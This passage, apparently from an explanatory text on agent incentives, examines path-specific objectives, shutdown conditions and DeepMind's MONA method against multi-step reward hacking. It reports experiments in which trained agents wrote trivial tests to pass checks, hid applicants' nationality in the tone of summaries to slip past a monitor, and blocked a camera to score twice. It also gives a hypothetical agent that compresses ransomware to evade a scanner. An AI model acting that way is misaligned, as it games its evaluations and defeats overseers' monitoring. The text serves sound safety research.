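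where $w$ is the variable's actual value, $w'$ is its baseline value, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In the recommender where inflaming posts win by 6 to 5, a penalty of 3 for an inflamed opinion reduces their score to 3, so the program shows calm posts. A penalty below 1 would change nothing, and designers can't read the right size off the diagram.

The penalty adds a path from the posts, through opinion, to the agent's utility, so it restores the ICI that the redesign removed. Carey notes that the agent will try to keep the variable close to its baseline. Suppose the baseline is the user's original calm opinion, and a friend has since made the user angry. Inflaming posts score 6 − 3 = 3 and ordinary calm posts score 5 − 3 = 2. If the program also has soothing posts that get 4 clicks and undo the friend's influence, they score 4, so it shows those and deliberately changes the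 user's mind.

Carey therefore recommends a PSO when the danger is that the program itself will manipulate users, because a PSO removes the incentive to do so and leaves people free to develop new interests. If the danger is that outside content creators will lead users to extremism, and the designers know what they want to preserve, Carey recommends a penalty, which gives the program a reason to defend users by suppressing such content. A penalty requires the designers to decide which opinions users should keep, while a PSO does not.

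The baseline can also be hard to measure. If it is the opinion a user would have held after seeing other posts, no experiment can measure it for that user. Carey suggests comparing the distribution of opinions under the two policies instead, which experiments can measure. But this comparison can miss changes that cancel out across users. If the program inflamed ten calm users and calmed ten inflamed ones, the distribution would stay the same even though twenty users' opinions had changed.

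Carey and Everitt set out conditions for shutdown that together guarantee the agent won't harm its overseer on average. The agent must obey instructions to stop and make sure that stopping does no harm, and the overseer must ask it to stop whenever carrying on would be worse. In the chatbot game, manipulation violates the last condition because manipulated users no longer ask the chatbot to stop when it harms them. An agent that must meet these conditions can't be indifferent to what its overseer knows. But designers would need a workable estimate of when carrying on is bad for the overseer, which requires some of the knowledge of human values they hoped to do without.

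## Training language models without credit for later steps

A language model that learns from rewards may have no planning model for its designers to edit, because training strengthens the kinds of output that earned high rewards. In January 2025, Sebastian Farquhar, who had also worked on path-specific objectives, and six colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to remove routes to reward from this process. They called it MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and published it at the machine-learning conference ICML later that year. Under MONA, each action earns credit for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of its future value, but never for what actually happens later.

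MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high total reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps. The office assistant would be doing this if it e-mailed head office in the morning and collected full marks in the afternoon. MONA does nothing to prevent single-step hacks, such as a flattering answer that wins a high rating.

### What each action earns

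In state $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the action with the highest expected total over the rest of the task:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i}\, r_T\right]\right).$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward at step $j$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. MONA replaces the sum over later rewards with an overseer's approval:

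$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)\right).$$

The term $r^I$ is the immediate reward. The approval, $r^A$, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another language model. A MONA agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from an overseer whose approval reflects how each step helps.

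The change to the training program is small. Designers let the agent complete whole tasks as usual, then split the record of each task into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward, and apply their normal update. As a result, a reward at step 5 no longer strengthens what the agent did at step 2.

In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) interviewed Lindner, a member of the team. Lindner said that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is already close to MONA, because each rating covers a single response. The two approaches differ for agents that work for a long time. Designers might stop such an agent after an hour and judge whether its approach is sound, rather than let it work for a day and score the result.

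### The path test applied to MONA

Theorem 3.1 of *MONA* compares the incentives of the two kinds of agent when they choose action $a_i$. In its diagram, $s_i$ is the state immediately after that action, whereas in the formulas above it is the state before. An ordinary agent has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on every state and reward from step $i$ onwards, while a MONA agent has one on $s_i$, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$ but no later state or reward.

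The proof applies the path test from *Agent Incentives*:

1. For an ordinary agent, all the rewards from $r_i$ to $r_T$ are utility nodes. For every $j \ge i$, the path $a_i \to s_i \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$ passes through $s_j$ and ends at $r_j$. The diagram therefore admits an ICI on both.
2. For a MONA agent choosing $a_i$, the only utility nodes are $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$. The action influences both of them through $s_i$, so the agent has a possible ICI on $s_i$ and on the two rewards.
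3. The action also has a path to each later state $s_j$. But arrows from $s_j$ lead only forward in time, and no utility node for $a_i$ lies there. No path to utility runs through $s_j$, so there is no ICI on it. The same holds for the later rewards.

As always with this test, the third step holds whatever the probabilities are, while the other two show only that an incentive is possible.

BoMAI's diagram likewise has no path from an episode's actions through the outside world to that episode's rewards. MONA applies the same restriction to each action rather than to a whole episode. It doesn't need a sealed room, because an action's effects can spread through the world as long as they don't influence the credit for that action. The recommender rewarded for predicted clicks is a special case of MONA in which approval replaces the immediate reward entirely.

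The agent keeps its ICI on the approval, so it still has reason to make an action look more promising than it is. It can also do harm within a step. *MONA* therefore advises designers to make each step too small, with a margin of safety, for the agent to do anything unacceptably dangerous. Nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for an agent far more capable than people.

### Three experiments

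The team tested MONA on two language-model tasks and one simple board game. In the language-model tasks, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards strengthened earlier actions.

In the coding task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote the solution. A frozen copy of the same model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The solution's score was the share of those ten tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. The grade for the tests counted a tenth as much as the solution's score.

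Suppose, as an invented example, that thorough tests get a grade of 0.9 and the agent's code passes 60% of them, while trivial tests get 0.8 and the code passes them all. Ignoring length and weighting the grade by 0.1, ordinary training credits the thorough tests with 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 and the trivial ones with 0.08 + 1 = 1.08, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the thorough tests score higher, 0.09 to 0.08.

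Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less reward than ordinary training, but its code did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent, given a sorting problem, wrote the same test ten times using an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list.

The researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions, because otherwise it was too good at these problems for training to improve it. Without that instruction, ordinary training still led to the hack, and the agent learned nothing new from MONA.

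Filan asked why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests too, since a trivial test can be perfectly correct. Lindner thought it was mainly because the grader scored broader tests somewhat higher, even though its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team had not tried a grader that scored correctness alone. If trivial and broader tests had both received 0.09, the MONA agent would have had no incentive to write one rather than the other, and its choice would have depended on its tendencies before training.

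Under MONA, the agent could also cheat within the second step by writing code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. It sometimes did so, though the penalty for length discouraged this.

In the loan task, the same model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. The researchers built the data so that the right decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while an applicant's income and expenses indicated the right decision 70% of the time. Correct decisions scored 1 and wrong ones −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor, again a frozen copy of the model, penalised any hint of nationality in the summary.

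Across five runs, MONA scored roughly 0.4 and ordinary training scored higher. The monitor found almost nothing to penalise in either case. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. For example, one applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent's summary described her debts as very low for her income when she was Welsh, and emphasised how little money she had left when she was English.

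MONA's decisions were less accurate here, as the designers intended, because the extra accuracy came from using nationality. But its summaries also had to contain enough information for a good decision, and nothing in the first step rewarded this. Lindner explained that each application held only five to ten relevant facts and the summaries had no length limit, so the agent could repeat most of the facts. Lindner would expect MONA to perform worse with longer applications and shorter summaries, unless the overseer also rewarded relevance.

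Filan also raised the possibility that an agent with no reason to reveal nationality might still write slightly different summaries for Welsh and English applicants. The second step would then earn reward for spotting the difference. Lindner thought stronger training might produce this. Theorem 3.1 doesn't rule it out, because the first step would reveal nationality only as a side effect.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a four-by-four board with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want it to push in only one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The researchers based approval on the reward they calculated a well-behaved expert would go on to collect from each position. Blocking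 the camera doesn't help this expert, so the agent gets no extra approval for doing it.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) took the results for neural-network agents from the team's released data and added a test with a less reliable overseer.

| Training method | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
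| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

For the last row, Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. The agent didn't hack, but it seldom did the task either. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The run lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath tried most settings only once. With longer training, the agent might learn to do the task, or it might learn to hack.

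The DeepMind team also varied how many steps of later reward counted, from 1 to the full 50. When enough steps counted, agents began to block the camera. When the team added random noise to the approval, agents with very short horizons failed at the task, but the researchers could still find a horizon that produced the intended behaviour. Lindner gave a rough range of 5 to 15 steps. The upper end depends on how many steps the hack takes, which designers won't know for a hack they haven't thought of. Human misjudgements are also seldom random, and Lindner agreed that an overseer who systematically favoured the opening moves of a hack would be a more serious problem.

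### How outcomes return through approval

Theorem 3.1 holds only if no arrow leads from later states to the approval. If the overseer waits to see how the task turns out before grading the first action, the diagram gains the path $a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to r_i^A$. The agent then has a possible ICI on $s_{i+1}$ again, even though the formula for its objective still contains only one step.

Approval that imitates the outcome can have the same effect. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen model and used the score of its decision as the approval. The trained agent could no longer coordinate with its own later steps, but it learned to influence the frozen model through the tone of the summary. Changing the applicant's nationality again changed the decisions.

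*MONA* describes a range of ways to produce approval, which become less safe as the real outcome plays a larger part:

| Basis for approval | How a hack could still earn credit |
|---|---|
| How the overseer expects to finish the task personally | Only if the action misleads the overseer at once |
| How useful the overseer expects the action to be if the agent carries on | If the overseer foresees a high reward but misunderstands its cause |
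| A forecast by a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | If forecasters foresee the reward and don't mention that it comes from a hack |
| The result when the overseer finishes the task, in reality or in a simulation | If the agent can nudge the overseer into completing the hack |
| The result when the agent finishes the task in a simulation | If the hack works in the simulation |
| The real final reward | In every way open to an ordinary agent |

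The team used the second method in its main experiments and expects it to be the right choice in many cases. According to Filan, it would fail when the overseer foresees that an action will lead to a high reward but doesn't foresee the unwanted way of getting it, because the overseer would then approve of the first step of a hack. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward gives the action no credit for it, and one who foresees both the reward and the unwanted method can disapprove.

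In Filan's example, an agent sets up a company or a computer program with a sensible-looking target. The overseer may correctly predict that the company or program will meet the target but have no idea how. Lindner accepted the example and said the team had no general answer to it. Lindner thought this should be rare when a person imagines the consequences step by step, but could easily happen with a prediction market. The recommender's badly fitted click model had the same fault, because it predicted the clicks correctly without showing where they came from.

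### What an overseer cannot foresee

An agent that learns only what its overseer can appreciate will miss some good plans. In 2016, the program AlphaGo baffled top players with move 37 of its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the move later proved brilliant. *MONA* says that an agent trained with its method would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this too pessimistic. Commentators found the move unusual but could see some sense in it once it was played, so the best players of the time might have rated it highly. Filan suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval to see how far it could surpass that amateur.

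A MONA agent can surpass its overseer because judging an action is often easier than thinking of it. *MONA* proves a version of this. Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the total reward that an expert with policy $\pi$ expects from state $s$, and let $Q_\pi(s,a)$ be the total if the agent takes action $a$ and the expert then carries on. If the approval for an action is the expert's expected total from the next state, MONA picks the action with the highest $Q_\pi(s,a)$. Then

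$$\max_a Q_\pi(s,a) \ge Q_\pi(s,\pi(s)) = V_\pi(s),$$

so the agent's choice is at least as good as the expert's would have been. Making such a choice at every step can't lower the total, which means that the agent earns at least as much as one that copies the expert perfectly.

This guarantee covers the measured reward, which may differ from what the designers want. *MONA* also proves that if the expert earns the highest possible measured reward, so does the MONA agent. In Camera Dropbox, the policy with the highest measured reward blocks the camera, and a MONA agent that learned from that policy's approval would block it too. MONA was safe in the experiment because the expert whose approval it learned from would never have pushed in a second box.

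The team found no theorem showing that short horizons are safe in general, or even that longer horizons are more effective. In one counterexample, an agent chooses between two three-step paths. The upper path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, totaling 91, and the lower path gives −1, 10 and −100, totaling −91. An agent that counts only the first reward takes the upper path. One that counts two rewards compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path, while one that counts all three takes the upper path again. A short-sighted agent can find a good plan by luck, and it could find the start of a hack the same way.

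In 2025 the team advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking. In the paper's example of how this could change, an agent told to make money starts sending out ransomware, and a program that scans outgoing code catches it. If the developers use the scanner's warnings as a penalty in ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent gets no reward for compressing the code unless the overseer considers that useful, even if the overseer has never thought about scanners.

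*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists MONA as a method for dealing with agents that hide bad intentions in long chains of reasoning. The loan experiment gives this some support, but the agent there hid one fact in a short summary. In 2025 Lindner most wanted to see MONA tested in a more realistic setting, and was also interested in studying the idea on models trained to reason at length before answering.

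### Optimal policies and trained networks

Theorem 3.1 describes agents that pick the best action for their objective. Training only pushes a network toward picking that action, and the team's experiments include two cases in which the network didn't learn to do so.

In one run of the loan task, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. An optimal agent would have mentioned it in every summary, but the one they trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still left it out and conveyed it through tone. They suspect that the model already avoided the subject before this training began, so it rarely mentioned nationality and training had few instances to reinforce.

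The other case was an auction game that the researchers left out of their main results because its outcome was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was willing to pay more than the other in half of them. They could have taken turns winning at a very low price. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them this and MONA not to. The ordinary agents tried various ways to coordinate, some of which brought higher rewards, but they ended up bidding competitively, as the MONA agents did. The researchers attribute this result to the difficulty of training two agents at once over long episodes, and a diagram would still show the incentive to collude.

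In Camera Dropbox, MONA also retrained a network that always blocked the camera. The network learned to push in a single box instead, in about as many steps as a new network needed. This worked because blocking the camera scored worse than making progress towards the hole. If the overseer had rated the two equally, the agent would still have had no ICI on its later rewards, but training would not have discouraged it from blocking the camera.

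A network might also pursue aims that its rewards never favoured. *MONA* states that the method removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee how the model will behave. If developers succeed in giving a model a lasting character, that character may have long-term goals. Lindner conceded to Filan that a model that already planned far ahead could choose actions that won approval now and also served its plan. He thought MONA was much less likely to create such a model from one that had no such plan.

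Habits may also spread from one task to another. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, cites evidence from production systems that reward hacking learned in one environment generalises to broader misalignment. Suppose ordinary training on coding problems teaches a model to write trivial tests, and its developers then have it review contracts without giving it any reward. The diagram for contract review has no utility node, so the agent has no ICI. The model may still cut corners, because it is the same network that learned to do so on coding problems. To predict its behaviour, an analyst would need to know about every environment that shaped it.

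If hacking does spread in this way, preventing it during training becomes more valuable, because an agent can't carry over a hack it never learned. But MONA prevents only multi-step hacks, and the team tested its agents only on the kind of task used in training. The experiments therefore don't show whether an agent that learns single-step hacks under MONA would misbehave elsewhere.

Su's own experiment suggests another way that a diagram can fail to predict what a network does. In 240 runs with two language models and 60 tasks, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded. An analyst who drew the promised reward as a utility node would have expected an effect. Training on a reward changes a network, but a trained network need not respond to a reward that is only described in its prompt.

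### Causal models inside the agent

The theory of ICIs assumes an agent that reasons about causes, and a later result makes this assumption easier to defend. According to *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that learning a causal model is essential for a robust policy, one that keeps working when conditions change.

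The coin-collecting agent described earlier illustrates the idea. The coin never moved during training, so the agent could do well without learning that the coin mattered. To do well wherever the coin was, an agent would need to have learned what its success depended on.

If capable agents contain causal models, analysts have better grounds for using causal diagrams to predict what those agents do. But the result concerns what an agent knows, which is separate from what it pursues. The redesigned recommender, for example, could know exactly how posts change opinions and still gain nothing by changing them. An agent's model also needn't match the diagram its designers drew. An agent with a more accurate model is more likely to find a causal path that the designers left out.

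Hahm and colleagues used diagrams differently, having language models draw a CID of each task before acting, consult it while they worked, and revise it as they learned more. On 4,050 test cases involving harmful code, GPT-4o refused 47% of the time with a diagram, 31% with a standard safety prompt and 18% with neither. Even with the diagram, it ran harmful code successfully in 42% of cases. A program checked every diagram for faults such as loops and disconnected parts, but did not check whether the arrows were correct.

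In *MONA*, the researchers tested the trained network directly by changing an applicant's nationality, keeping the rest of the application the same, and looking at the decision. The test exposed a route from nationality to the decision that the monitor had missed, and it would have done so whether the network had learned the behaviour from this reward or from earlier training. But the researchers knew to change nationality because they had built the data around it.
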